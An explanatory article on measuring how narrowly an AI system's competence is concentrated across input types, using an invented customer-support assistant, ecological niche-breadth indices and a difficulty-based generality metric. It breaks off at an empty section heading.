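# Measuring how narrowly an AI system's competence is concentrated

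## What does it mean for a system's competence to be concentrated?

An AI system's competence is concentrated when the system does well on a small part of the requests it could receive and poorly on much of the rest. People can easily miss this in ordinary use because the requests a system handles well are often the ones it receives most. To measure concentration, an evaluator compares how often the system succeeds on its actual requests with how often it would succeed across some wider range, and then asks what would happen if the requests changed.

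An invented customer-support assistant makes the arithmetic concrete. It receives five types of request:

| Request type | Share of traffic | Success rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 98% | 8.8% |
| Passwords | 30% | 95% | 13.2% |
| Refunds | 10% | 80% | 17.5% |
| Technical faults | 7% | 40% | 36.8% |
| Unsupported language | 3% | 10% | 23.7% |

Weighted by traffic, the assistant succeeds on 88.6% of requests (0.50 × 98 + 0.30 × 95 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.07 × 40 + 0.03 × 10). If the five request types were equally common, it would succeed on 64.6%. The success rate on each type is the same in both calculations, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from the weights.

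### Competence and the two sets of weights

Both figures summarise one function, $c(x)$, the probability that the system handles an input $x$ acceptably by a stated standard. This is the system's competence on $x$. It has to be a probability because the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran sixteen AI agents three times on each of 555 simulated customer-relations tasks. The best agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on an average of 85.5% of tasks per round, but on only 78.2% in all three rounds.

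The words "by a stated standard" also matter, because a system's success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 500 support scenarios they derived from real call transcripts. A rule-based checker, which mainly verified that the model had called the required tools and ended the conversation, passed GPT-5.4 on 90.6% of them. Other language models, judging whether GPT-5.4 had properly resolved the request and followed the company's procedure, passed it on between 33.8% and 58.6%, depending on the judge. The five success rates in the table therefore hold only for one fixed standard, and a stricter one would change them all.

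Evaluators can't measure $c$ separately for every request a customer might write, so they sort inputs into groups, called input types, and measure a rate for each. An input type can be defined by conditions instead of topic. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, studied a vision system that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, and related its performance to conditions such as rain, dusk and night. An operator could then set a requirement for a condition, for instance that the system must detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny.

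Such a requirement is an acceptance threshold, the lowest competence at which someone is willing to rely on the system for that type of input. Coverage is the share of inputs on which competence reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the support assistant qualifies only on billing and passwords, which make up 80% of its traffic but are only two of the five types. At 75%, it also qualifies on refunds.

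A share of inputs is always a share of some population of inputs. The deployment distribution, $P$, is how often each input occurs in the system's actual use, given here by the traffic column. The reference distribution, $Q$, is the weighted range of inputs against which someone wants to judge breadth. Here it gives each type a weight of one fifth. The two averages are $\sum_i P_i c_i$ = 88.6% and $\sum_i Q_i c_i$ = 64.6%. Competence is concentrated to the degree that its high values fall in a small part of $Q$.

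A company can usually estimate $P$ by counting, but an evaluator has to choose $Q$, and equal weights are only the most convenient choice. *ProAgentBench* (2026) sorts 7,222 real interactions with language models by purpose. Information lookup makes up 35% and general knowledge questions 20%. The other purposes are rarer, down to error correction, which occurred once. Equal weights over the fifteen named categories would make that one interaction count as much as all 2,535 lookups. The average also depends on how the evaluator defines the types. If the support company listed ten unsupported languages separately, each with a 10% success rate, the equal-weight average would drop from 64.6% to 29.5% without any change in the assistant. Anyone who reports a figure under $Q$ should therefore explain $Q$. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, has evaluators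 report how the overall result relates to the breakdown and what weighting, if any, they chose.

### What an average leaves out

A request type can change a weighted average by at most its weight. The assistant succeeds on 10% of requests in unsupported languages, which are 3% of traffic, so failing on all of them would lower its overall success rate of 88.6% by only 0.3 points. A team that tracks only this overall rate gains more by raising billing from 98% to 100% (one point) than by raising unsupported languages from 10% to 40% (0.9 points). Yet technical faults and unsupported languages together make up 10% of traffic and 60% of failures.

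*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the same effect in research that uses simulated respondents in place of people. Accuracy over the full sample is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups, and the paper advises researchers to report the worst group's result beside it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example, in which an imaging model can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer subtype.

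Benchmarks also weight topics by the number of questions they devote to each. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, imagine a biology test in which one subfield supplies most of the questions. A model that is good only at that subfield will look good at biology overall. Giving a hard topic more weight can also make a system look worse than it is on the other topics. In the benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues, customer support is the largest of the nine domains, with 125 of the 555 tasks, and the hardest, with a mean success rate of 56% against 77% for the next-hardest. All sixteen systems score lower there than they do overall. A firm that wanted an agent for everything except support could probably expect better performance than the overall score suggests.

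The weights given to different tasks can decide which of two systems looks better. *XYEval* (2026) reports success rates on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 84.0% on airline tasks and 97.4% on telecom tasks, while GPT-5.5 scores 90.0% and 87.7%. At these rates, a business that handles only these two kinds of request would find that GPT-5.5 succeeds more often if telecom makes up less than about 38% of requests, and Gemini succeeds more often if it makes up more.

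### Narrow, weak, or uneven at random

An assistant that succeeded 64.6% of the time on every type would be weak but not narrow. It would average 64.6% under both $P$ and $Q$, matching the support assistant's average under $Q$. The support assistant is narrow because it is strong on only a few types, which happen to be the busy ones.

Now take the same five success rates and deal them out to the five types at random. Over all possible deals, the traffic-weighted average comes to 64.6% again. A single deal can land anywhere from 34.6%, with the rates in reverse order, to 88.6%, which is the actual order and the most flattering one possible. So the gap between the two averages,

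$$\sum_i P_i c_i - \sum_i Q_i c_i = \sum_i (P_i - Q_i)\, c_i,$$

measures how closely competence follows traffic. A gap near zero does not show that the system is even, since strengths and weaknesses may simply fall without regard to traffic. To detect that, one has to look at the profile of success rates itself, either through an index of breadth or, as in work on "jaggedness", by comparison with a human profile.

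Some of the unevenness in any measured profile is due to chance. Two models in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, tie at 64.32% overall. Nano scores 81% on retail and 32% on customer support, while Nemotron scores 74% and 42% and is, in the paper's words, "more evenly weak". If the nine domains are weighted equally, Nano leads by 69.9% to 67.1%. Nearly all of that lead comes from marketing, a domain of 21 tasks, on which Nano passed five more than Nemotron. Without marketing, the averages are 67.9% and 67.7%. The difference on customer support is better evidence about the two models than any difference in the smallest domains, because it is based on 125 tasks.

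Chance can also affect results within one type of task. The assistant's 40% on technical faults might mean that it always solves two faults in five and never solves the others, or that it has a 40% chance with each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. They measure consistency by running every task several times, taking its success rate $\hat p$, and averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over the tasks. An assistant that always or never succeeds on a given fault scores 1, while one with a 40% chance each time would score about 0.04. They tested 15 models with five runs per task and found low consistency throughout. The difference matters in practice because a company can learn to send predictable failures to a human agent, but with random failures it can only retry or check every answer.

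### Three ways the requests can change

As long as $P$ does not change, the weak types do the support company little harm. The risk is distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to measure the system and the data it later receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) formally defines this as a change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$, and researchers classify shifts by what stays fixed.

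In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Suppose the company launches in a new country, and unsupported-language requests rise from 3% to 23% of traffic while billing falls from 50% to 30%. The success rate for each type of request stays the same, but the overall rate drops from 88.6% to 71.0%. The mix can also change within a type. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change confined to certain regions of the inputs "local". If harder faults displaced easier ones, the 40% success rate would fall while the shares in the table stayed the same.

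*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines label shift, under its older name of prior probability shift, as a change in the overall frequency of each correct answer while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. If 80% of refund requests deserve approval, and the assistant gets 95% of those right but only 20% of the ones it should decline, its success rate on refunds is 80%. If the share that deserves approval then falls to 40%, and both kinds of request are worded as before, success on refunds drops to 50% and the overall rate to 85.6%.

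In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in loan policy. The same would happen if the support company shortened its refund window from 30 days to 14. Suppose 30% of refund requests arrive after day 14 but within 30 days, and the assistant keeps approving all of them, which was correct under the old policy. Success on refunds again falls from 80% to 50%, and the overall rate falls to 85.6%.

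The last two cases produce identical averages but call for different repairs. After a covariate shift, the company can keep its measured success rates and reweight them. After a label shift, it can keep the 95% and the 20% and apply them to the new mix of answers. A concept shift invalidates the old verdicts, so someone has to check answers again. Monitoring incoming requests won't reveal the shift, because the requests have not changed. The cases can also be hard to tell apart. If the text of a refund request determines whether it should be approved, the label shift above also changes the mix of inputs, which makes it a covariate shift too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes this overlap and rules it out by stipulation. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two, so the analyst has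 to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

A competition that Facebook launched in 2019 to detect manipulated videos shows how much a shift in the data can matter. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) compare two entries that scored about 83% and 82% on videos Facebook had made, but about 57% and 65% on videos from Facebook's users. The first entry fell from 1st place to 905th, and the second rose from 4th to 1st. They write that the competitors had mostly built detectors of swapped faces, which are only one kind of manipulation.

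### Who needs such a measure, and where the question comes from

McGregor and Hostetler hold that the likelihood of an incident depends on both how a system performs and how likely it is to receive inputs it cannot handle. Whoever deploys a system has to know both. Using the breakdown, the support company could send technical faults and unsupported languages to its staff and let the assistant answer the other 90% of requests, at a success rate of 95%. According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), evaluators face a trade-off because test data that reflect the intended use give a better picture of performance in practice, but a test tailored too closely to one context may not generalize to others. The average may not matter to users, since a customer who writes in an unsupported language has a 10% chance of getting help regardless of the success rate for everyone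 else.

The question in its present form goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which separates skill at a task from breadth of generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. Chollet divides this ability into levels. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known distribution, such as a billing question in unfamiliar wording. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet argues that measuring skill at a task is adequate if and only if handling that task as first specified is all anyone wants from the system, so narrowness is not a defect in an assistant whose owner wants it only to answer billing questions.

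Chollet would not accept success rates across a wide set of tasks as a measure of generalization, though. He argued that developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that a test with more tasks still measures skill if all the tasks are known in advance. The support company could train its assistant on thousands of translated requests and bring unsupported languages up to 95%. The assistant's competence would be much less concentrated, but it might be no better at handling something neither it nor its developers had met before.

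## How can the breadth of competence be put into one number?

An index of breadth combines a system's success rates on many input types into one number. Most of the indices below come from ecology, where they measure niche breadth, for example to compare animals that eat many foods with animals that eat few. All are easy to compute for the support assistant, but each loses some information and depends on how the evaluator divided and weighted the inputs.

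### Counting the types that pass

Coverage is the simplest index. At a threshold of 80%, the assistant passes on billing, passwords and refunds, which make up 60% of $Q$ (equal weights) and 90% of $P$ (traffic). A manager can act on that figure because each type either passes or doesn't. But refunds score exactly 80%, so a threshold of 81% would cut coverage to 40% of $Q$. Coverage also stays at 60% whether the assistant solves 79% of technical faults or none of them. Averaging coverage over every threshold from 0 to 100% avoids the arbitrary choice, but the result is just mean competence, 64.6%, because each type passes at a share of thresholds equal to its competence (98% for billing, 95% for passwords).

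Krebs (2021), in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, describes the ecological counterpart, the number of foods that each exceed some minimum share of an animal's diet. Krebs calls the choice of cutoff "completely arbitrary" and suggests 5% for many species. For desert lizards, this count closely tracks a more complex index.

A simple count can miss differences in specialization. *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks* (Blüthgen, Menzel and Blüthgen, 2006) compared records of pollinators visiting flowers in British meadows and Argentinean forests. Observers had seen 15% of the possible pairs of plant and pollinator in the meadows and 13% in the forests, so the two places look similar by that measure. An index that also used the frequency of each pairing put specialization at 0.24 in the meadows and 0.63 in the forests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

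### An effective number of types

To use the whole profile of success rates, an evaluator can treat it like a diet. Write $\bar c = \sum_i Q_i c_i$ for mean competence, here 0.646, and weight each type by its success:

$$s_i = \frac{Q_i\, c_i}{\bar c}$$

If requests arrived in the proportions of $Q$, $s_i$ would be type $i$'s share of all successes. For the assistant, the shares are 30.3% for billing, 29.4% for passwords, 24.8% for refunds, 12.4% for technical faults and 3.1% for unsupported languages.

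The entropy of these shares, $H(s) = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$, measures how evenly the successes are spread. Here it is 1.43 nats, and $e^{1.43}$ is about 4.2, so the successes are as spread out as if they were divided evenly among 4.2 types. Levins' niche breadth, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, gives 3.9. Both figures would be 5 if the assistant did equally well on all five types and 1 if it succeeded on only one.

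Colwell and Futuyma (1971), in *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap*, credit both formulas to the ecologist Richard Levins, who suggested them in 1968 to measure how widely a species spreads across foods or habitats. They note that $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ is the inverse of the "measure of concentration" that Simpson published in 1949.

The two formulas are close relatives. Petraitis (1981), in *Algebraic and Graphical Relationships Among Niche Breadth Measures*, showed that a single function covers five measures of niche breadth, including Levins', and that the choice among them depends on how the experimenter wants to weight the data. The function resembles one that the ecologist Mark Hill had proposed for diversity:

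$$\left(\sum_i s_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

With $a = 0$, the result is 5, the number of types on which the assistant ever succeeds. The result approaches the entropy figure of 4.2 as $a$ approaches 1, equals Levins' 3.9 at $a = 2$, and falls toward 3.3 as $a$ grows without limit. A larger $a$ gives more influence to the strongest types. If the assistant's success rate on unsupported languages fell from 10% to zero, the entropy figure would drop from 4.2 to 3.8, but Levins' would drop only from 3.9 to 3.7. Entropy is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who worries about neglected types.

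Rescaling can make the two measures seem to disagree more than they do. Krebs calculates the breadth of the whiptail lizard's diet using data from 1,975 animals and 19 categories of food. On a scale from 0 to 1, the breadth is 0.71 by entropy and 0.27 by Levins' measure. In effective numbers of foods, the same results are 8.2 and 5.8. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the convention of dividing entropy by its maximum on a logarithmic scale.

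### KL divergence and its ceiling

KL divergence compares the shares $s$ with the reference distribution directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{Q_i} = \sum_i s_i \ln \frac{c_i}{\bar c} = -\ln \bar c + \sum_i s_i \ln c_i$$

For the assistant it is 0.18 nats. When the types have equal weights, it gives no information beyond the entropy, since it equals $\ln 5 - H(s)$, or 1.61 − 1.43, but it works for any $Q$. It also converts into a proportion, $e^{-0.18} = 0.84$, which is the same as 4.2 effective types out of 5. Ecologists call this proportion Petraitis's $W$. Zaccarelli's *Likelihood measure of niche breadth*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, gives the formula.

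In the last form of the equation, every $\ln c_i$ is zero or negative because no success rate exceeds 1, so KL cannot exceed $-\ln \bar c$. Mean competence is 64.6%, which makes this upper limit 0.44. The assistant's KL is 0.26 below the limit because many of its successes come from types on which it also sometimes fails.

A system reaches the ceiling only when it either always succeeds or always fails on each type. Its mean competence then equals its coverage, the share of $Q$ on which it works, so KL equals minus the log of coverage. A system that always succeeded on three of the five types and never on the other two would have a KL of $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51.

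A high KL therefore guarantees low mean competence (at 1 nat, the mean is at most 37%), but a low KL guarantees very little. A system that always succeeds on 19 of 20 equally weighted types and always fails on the twentieth has a KL of only 0.05, although it is useless to everyone who needs the twentieth. Once a system succeeds on most of $Q$, the index can vary only slightly, which is a limitation now that many systems do.

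Two works on artificial agents use the same quantity, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, model organizations whose members can each process only a limited amount of information. They define an agent's specialization as the KL divergence of its prior, meaning its default mix of actions, from a uniform distribution, divided by the log of the number of actions. This equals one minus normalized entropy. One of their examples is a call center with 24 kinds of call, each with its own best response. In one arrangement, six agents at the final stage each choose among four responses. An agent that used its four equally often would score 0.56. That narrowness is useful because other agents route the right calls to it.

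Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, applies the formula to programs that compete to predict things such as weather or commodity prices. Whenever a program wins a round, its "affinity" for the current conditions goes up. Mean specialization across six domains was 0.75, compared with about 0.13 for random baselines. In a domain with four sets of conditions, a score of 0.75 corresponds to an effective number of about 1.4 sets.

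The support assistant would score 0.11 on the same scale, but that score isn't comparable with Li's 0.75. Affinity measures the conditions under which a program beats its rivals, so a program with a high index could still predict nearly as well under other conditions. Gottwald and Braun's index likewise describes which actions an agent tends to choose, not whether they succeed.

### The Gini coefficient

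Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality, and it can also measure how unevenly success is spread across types. It equals the average absolute difference between two types' success rates, divided by twice the mean success rate. The average covers all ordered pairs of types, including each type paired with itself. For the assistant, the coefficient is 0.370 / (2 × 0.646), or about 0.29. It would be 0 if the assistant succeeded equally often on all five types, and 0.8 if it succeeded on only one.

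The Gini coefficient depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The differences between types are the same either way, but the mean failure rate is only 35.4%, so the Gini coefficient of the failure rates is 0.52. For a system that rarely fails, the failure-based version is more informative.

### What these indices leave out

Unlike the shares of a diet, success rates don't have to add up to 100%, so a system can be good or bad at everything at once. Turning the rates into shares discards information about how good the system is overall. If all five of the assistant's success rates were halved, the shares would not change, and neither would the effective number of types, Levins' breadth, KL or the Gini coefficient. Mean competence, however, would fall to 32.3%, and coverage at 80% would fall to zero. An evaluator who reports any of the unchanged indices therefore has to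 report mean competence as well.

An improvement can also make a system look narrower. Suppose the company raises success on refunds from 80% to 95% and changes nothing else. KL rises slightly, from 0.176 to 0.180, because even more of the successes now come from the three strong types. For this assistant, any small improvement on a type already above 77% raises KL. Levins' breadth falls from 3.90 to 3.89, which also means narrower, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.29 to 0.27, which means broader. Coverage at 80% doesn't change. A team with a KL target could therefore have a reason not to improve refunds.

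Equal weights also make every index independent of which types are strong. Reversing the order of the five success rates would cut success on actual traffic to 34.6% but leave all the indices under $Q$ unchanged.

Researchers who study groups of models have also needed a second number. In *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) trained several image models on a mixture of six kinds of picture and tested whether the models had divided the work. They measure specialization by how well the kind of picture predicts which model does best. This measure can be close to 1 even when one model handles almost everything and the others have tiny niches, so the researchers also report how evenly the work is shared.

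Small samples make competence look more concentrated than it is. An assistant with a true success rate of 64.6% on every type, tested ten times on each, would show a KL of about 0.02 on average. Zaccarelli's documentation includes a test for this, which multiplies KL by twice the number of items in the diet. Here, successes take the place of diet items. With 100 trials of each type, the example assistant would have 323 successes and a test statistic of about 114, far above 9.5, the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. The test is too cautious here because it was built for diets and doesn't account for the limit of 100 successes per type.

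### Changing the reference distribution

So far $Q$ has given every type the same weight. If we instead weight types by traffic throughout, KL drops from 0.18 to 0.04 for the same assistant.

Ecologists debated a version of this problem in the 1970s. Levins' formula ignores how common each food is. Krebs recounts that Stuart Hurlbert objected to this in 1978 and argued that ecologists should scale an animal's use of a resource to its availability. The support company's records show why availability matters. In its traffic, 55% of the assistant's successes are on billing and only 0.3% on unsupported languages, which gives 2.8 effective types. Because the traffic is so uneven, even an assistant that never failed would get only 3.4. Hurlbert's index is $1/\sum_i (s_i^2/Q_i)$, with availability as $Q_i$, and it gives a perfect assistant a score of 1 whatever the traffic. The support assistant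 scores 0.95 against traffic and 0.78 against equal weights.

Correcting for availability removes one distortion but doesn't determine which reference to use. The assistant looks broad when measured against $P$ because its strengths match its traffic. If the success rates were reversed, KL against $P$ would be 0.35. $P$ is a reasonable reference for measuring how evenly the assistant serves its present customers, but it is close to the worst available choice for judging what would happen with other customers.

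Blüthgen and colleagues estimate availability from the interactions themselves. They point out that most networks have almost no independent counts of plants and animals, and that visits may reflect what a flower offers better than its abundance does, since a flower rich in nectar attracts more visitors. They also acknowledge that past competition may have already affected the totals. The support company has the same problem, because customers who got no help in their own language may have stopped writing. The 3% of its requests that are in unsupported languages could therefore be well below the real demand.

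### Changing the partition

"Specialized" only means covering few categories, so whether an animal counts as specialized depends on how a person draws the categories. Colwell and Futuyma describe a "familiar sophistry" that exploits this. A koala eats almost nothing but eucalyptus and a Virginia opossum eats nearly anything, but someone could call the koala a generalist among eucalyptus leaves and the opossum a specialist in garbage.

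Colwell and Futuyma illustrate this with an imaginary survey of soil mites along a slope from a dry hillside to a stream. If the sampling plots cover only part of the moisture range, the same mites living there turn up in a larger share of the plots and seem to have broader niches. They suspected that this had affected McNaughton and Wolf's 1970 finding that niches were narrower where there were more species. They thought the correlation "may be entirely spurious", since nobody had standardized the ranges. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by leaving out difficult inputs. When tested only on billing, passwords and refunds, the assistant averages 91%, with a KL of 0.004.

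Merging types has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator combines technical faults and unsupported languages into one type called "other", with a success rate of 25%, and gives each of the four remaining types a weight of one quarter. Mean competence rises from 64.6% to 74.5%, and every index improves:

| Measure | Five types, equal weights | Four types, equal weights | Five types, traffic weights |
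|---|---|---|---|
| Mean competence | 64.6% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Coverage at 80% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| KL (nats) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Petraitis's $W$ | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Hurlbert's index | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Splitting types mostly has the opposite effect. Listing ten unsupported languages separately lowers the equal-weight average to 29.5% and raises KL to 0.51. The effective number of types also rises, from 4.2 of 5 to 8.4 of 14, which on its own would suggest that the assistant had become broader. As a proportion of the types listed, however, it falls from 84% to 60%, which would suggest that the assistant had become narrower.

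Most of this comes from tying weights to the number of types. If "other" keeps the 40% of $Q$ that its two parts had, mean competence stays at 64.6%, and KL falls only to 0.15. If the ten languages share the 20% that the single type had, and the assistant does equally badly on all of them, KL does not change. In general, when weights carry over, merging types can never raise KL, so splitting them can never lower it. Krebs reports a similar asymmetry in ecology. With a suitable index, an ecologist can distinguish more resources than the animal does without harm, but distinguishing fewer can produce misleading comparisons. An evaluator should therefore divide inputs finely where there is enough data to measure each type, and set the weights separately.

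### How far the usual replies go

One reply is to publish the partition and the success rate for each type, so that readers can apply their own weights. This takes little effort and is worth doing. But readers can't split the published types, so they can't see any differences in success rate between types that the evaluator merged before publication.

Another option is to fix the partition before seeing any results. That would stop the company from gaining ten points by inventing an "other" type after learning which two types were worst. It can't show that the partition was sensible, and a fixed list also becomes outdated. If customers start sending photographs of damaged goods, those requests are either missing from the index or hidden within an existing type.

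The evaluator can also report results under several references, or under a range of them. If each type must have between 10% and 40% of the weight, the assistant's mean competence lies between 43.3% and 80.7%. The width of this interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of weights. The limits of 10% and 40% are also a choice, and no neutral reference exists that would make choosing unnecessary. Indices of "jaggedness" use a human profile as the reference, which is a choice too.

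To avoid relying on the observer's judgment, Colwell and Futuyma proposed weighting each habitat by how much its mix of species differs from that of the others, so that ten near-identical plots would not count as ten different places. An AI evaluator could weight types of task in the same way, using other AI systems in place of the other species. If every assistant that fails in Spanish also fails in Portuguese, the two languages probably deserve less weight than two unrelated types of task. The weights would then depend on which systems the evaluator had compared, and systems trained on similar data may well share the same weaknesses. Fifty years later, Krebs wrote that Colwell and Futuyma's proposal does not seem to have solved the problem of how to space the categories.

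Blüthgen and colleagues suggest a more modest check, pooling species step by step into genera, families and orders to see whether the result holds. On the support assistant, with weights carried over, merging the two weak types reduces KL from 0.18 to 0.15. Merging billing with passwords as well leaves it at 0.15, and adding refunds to that group brings it to 0.14. Most of the concentration therefore lies between the three strong types and the two weak ones. But pooling billing with unsupported languages, and passwords with technical faults, reduces KL to 0.01. Biologists can rule out a grouping like that because they have an established classification of species. Customer requests have no such classification, so anyone who prefers the first grouping has to argue that a billing question in English has more in common with a password reset than with a billing question in Welsh.

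## Is a system reliable on everything up to a given difficulty?

An evaluator who can't defend any way of grouping requests can order them by difficulty instead. A system then counts as broad if it succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed this idea and called the property generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

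They illustrate it with two imaginary agents that each answer 24 questions, four in each of six tasks, and get 62.5% right. The steady agent gets some questions right in every task, while the uneven one gets none right in two tasks. The variance between tasks is 0.016 for the steady agent and 0.203 for the uneven one, so the steady agent looks more general. Yet the steady agent gets every question in one subject area wrong, however easy, which doesn't show in the task scores because the tasks mix subjects. The uneven agent consistently answers the easy questions correctly and fails on harder ones. A coverage or entropy index calculated over the six tasks would also wrongly rate the steady agent as more general.

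### Capability, spread and generality

Write $\psi(h)$ for a system's success rate on all inputs of difficulty $h$. Plotting $\psi$ against $h$ gives the system's agent characteristic curve, and the area under the curve is its capability:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

A system that always succeeds up to difficulty 2 and never beyond it has a capability of 2. Unlike average success, capability weights every stretch of the difficulty scale equally, however many test items fall there. Adding any number of tasks that a system cannot solve lowers its average success but leaves its capability unchanged (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*).

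Generality depends on where along the scale the successes lie. Their expected difficulty is

$$H = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

If a system succeeds on everything up to $\Psi$ and on nothing harder, its successes are spread evenly between 0 and $\Psi$, so $H$ is half of $\Psi$. If the same capability includes some failures on easy inputs and some successes on hard ones, $H$ is larger. Spread measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

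$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Take three systems tested on difficulties from 0 to 4. Each is right half the time overall and has a capability of 2:

| System | $H$ | Spread | Generality | Normalized generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all of the easier half, none of the harder | 1 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Right half the time at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
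| Solves all of the harder half, none of the easier | 3 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −1 |

The last column puts generality on a fixed scale. If difficulty runs from 0 to $q$, the square of the spread lies between 0 and $2\Psi(q-\Psi)$, and a system with the same success rate everywhere falls exactly halfway, at $\Psi(q-\Psi)$. Normalized generality is

$$\gamma = \pm\sqrt{\frac{\left|\,S^2 - \Psi(q-\Psi)\,\right|}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}}$$

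with a plus sign if $S^2$ is below the halfway point and a minus sign if it is above. The published formula has no absolute value, so it takes the square root of a negative number for any system above zero. Keeping the sign outside the root gives the values that the researchers describe.

Normalizing makes results on different scales easier to compare, but it makes the score depend again on tasks the system has no chance of solving. Suppose the evaluator extends the test to difficulty 10, and the system that was right half the time at every difficulty fails all the new tasks. Its capability and spread both stay at 2, but its normalized generality rises from 0 to 0.87. An evaluator who reports normalized generality should therefore also report the spread and the range of difficulties tested.

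### Why a high value makes failures predictable

If a system's spread is zero, its capability alone determines which inputs it handles. A system with a capability of 2 handles every input with a difficulty below 2 and fails on every input above that, so a single success shows that it can handle everything easier. The more capable of two such systems solves everything the other solves.

Real systems rarely have a sharp cutoff, and spread indicates how gradually success declines as difficulty increases. If the decline follows a normal distribution, spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. A system with a capability of 2 and a spread of 0.25 would succeed about 98% of the time at difficulty 1.5 and 2% of the time at difficulty 2.5. With a spread of 1, it would succeed about 69% and 31% of the time.

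A company can use a sharp cutoff in difficulty to decide which requests to send to its staff. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that a weaker system that fails systematically is much easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

Failures can still be predictable when the value is low. Someone who has seen the curves can predict the system that solves only the harder half exactly as well as the one that solves only the easier half. The danger is that most people won't have seen them, and will assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. High generality makes that assumption safe. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that if capability stays the same, a more general system performs worse on the hardest tasks, where mistakes may be the most dangerous.

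Generality also can't distinguish failure on one type of request from random failure. Suppose each of the support assistant's five request types included requests of every difficulty from 0 to 4, in equal numbers, and the assistant answered everything correctly except requests in unsupported languages. It would succeed on 80% of requests at each difficulty, for a normalized generality of 0. The evaluator could tell from this score that something was wrong, even without having listed language as a type. But an assistant that failed on a random fifth of requests would also score 0, and so would one that failed on a random hundredth. Spread distinguishes the last assistant, at 0.40, from the other two, at 1.6. The evaluator can distinguish the first two only by running the same requests several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did to measure consistency.

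### What the 2021 experiments found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and computer programs. In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 Elithorn mazes, puzzles in which the solver must find the route through a lattice that collects the most dots. A maze's difficulty depends on features such as its size and the number of steps needed. Mean normalized generality was 0.31, and 13.3% of participants scored below zero, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The researchers suggest these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. Some may have been unlucky, since 23 mazes is not many for estimating one person's curve.

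The correlation between capability and generality among these participants was only 0.03, which is a good reason to report both.

Another experiment used letter series, in which the solver has to work out a missing letter. The researchers measured difficulty with Levin's $Kt$, which depends on how long a program must be, and how long it must run, to produce the series. The 48 human participants had a mean normalized generality of 0.45, which is fairly high given that the difficulty scale came from the theory of computation and was not based on human performance.

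The researchers compared these people with 12 programs, several of which gave the same letter every time. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on these progressions but missed simple ones that followed other patterns. The curve showed this specialization even though nobody had sorted the series by type. None of these programs resembles a current system, so the comparison is only historical evidence about AI.

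The same is true of the object recognition results, which came from data published in 2018. People, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the easiest images, only people and macaques always stayed above 60% accuracy. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92 across the eight groups, but the researchers caution that the design may have caused this. The images covered only a small range of difficulties, where a highly capable group will have a steep curve almost automatically.

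### How much depends on the difficulty scale

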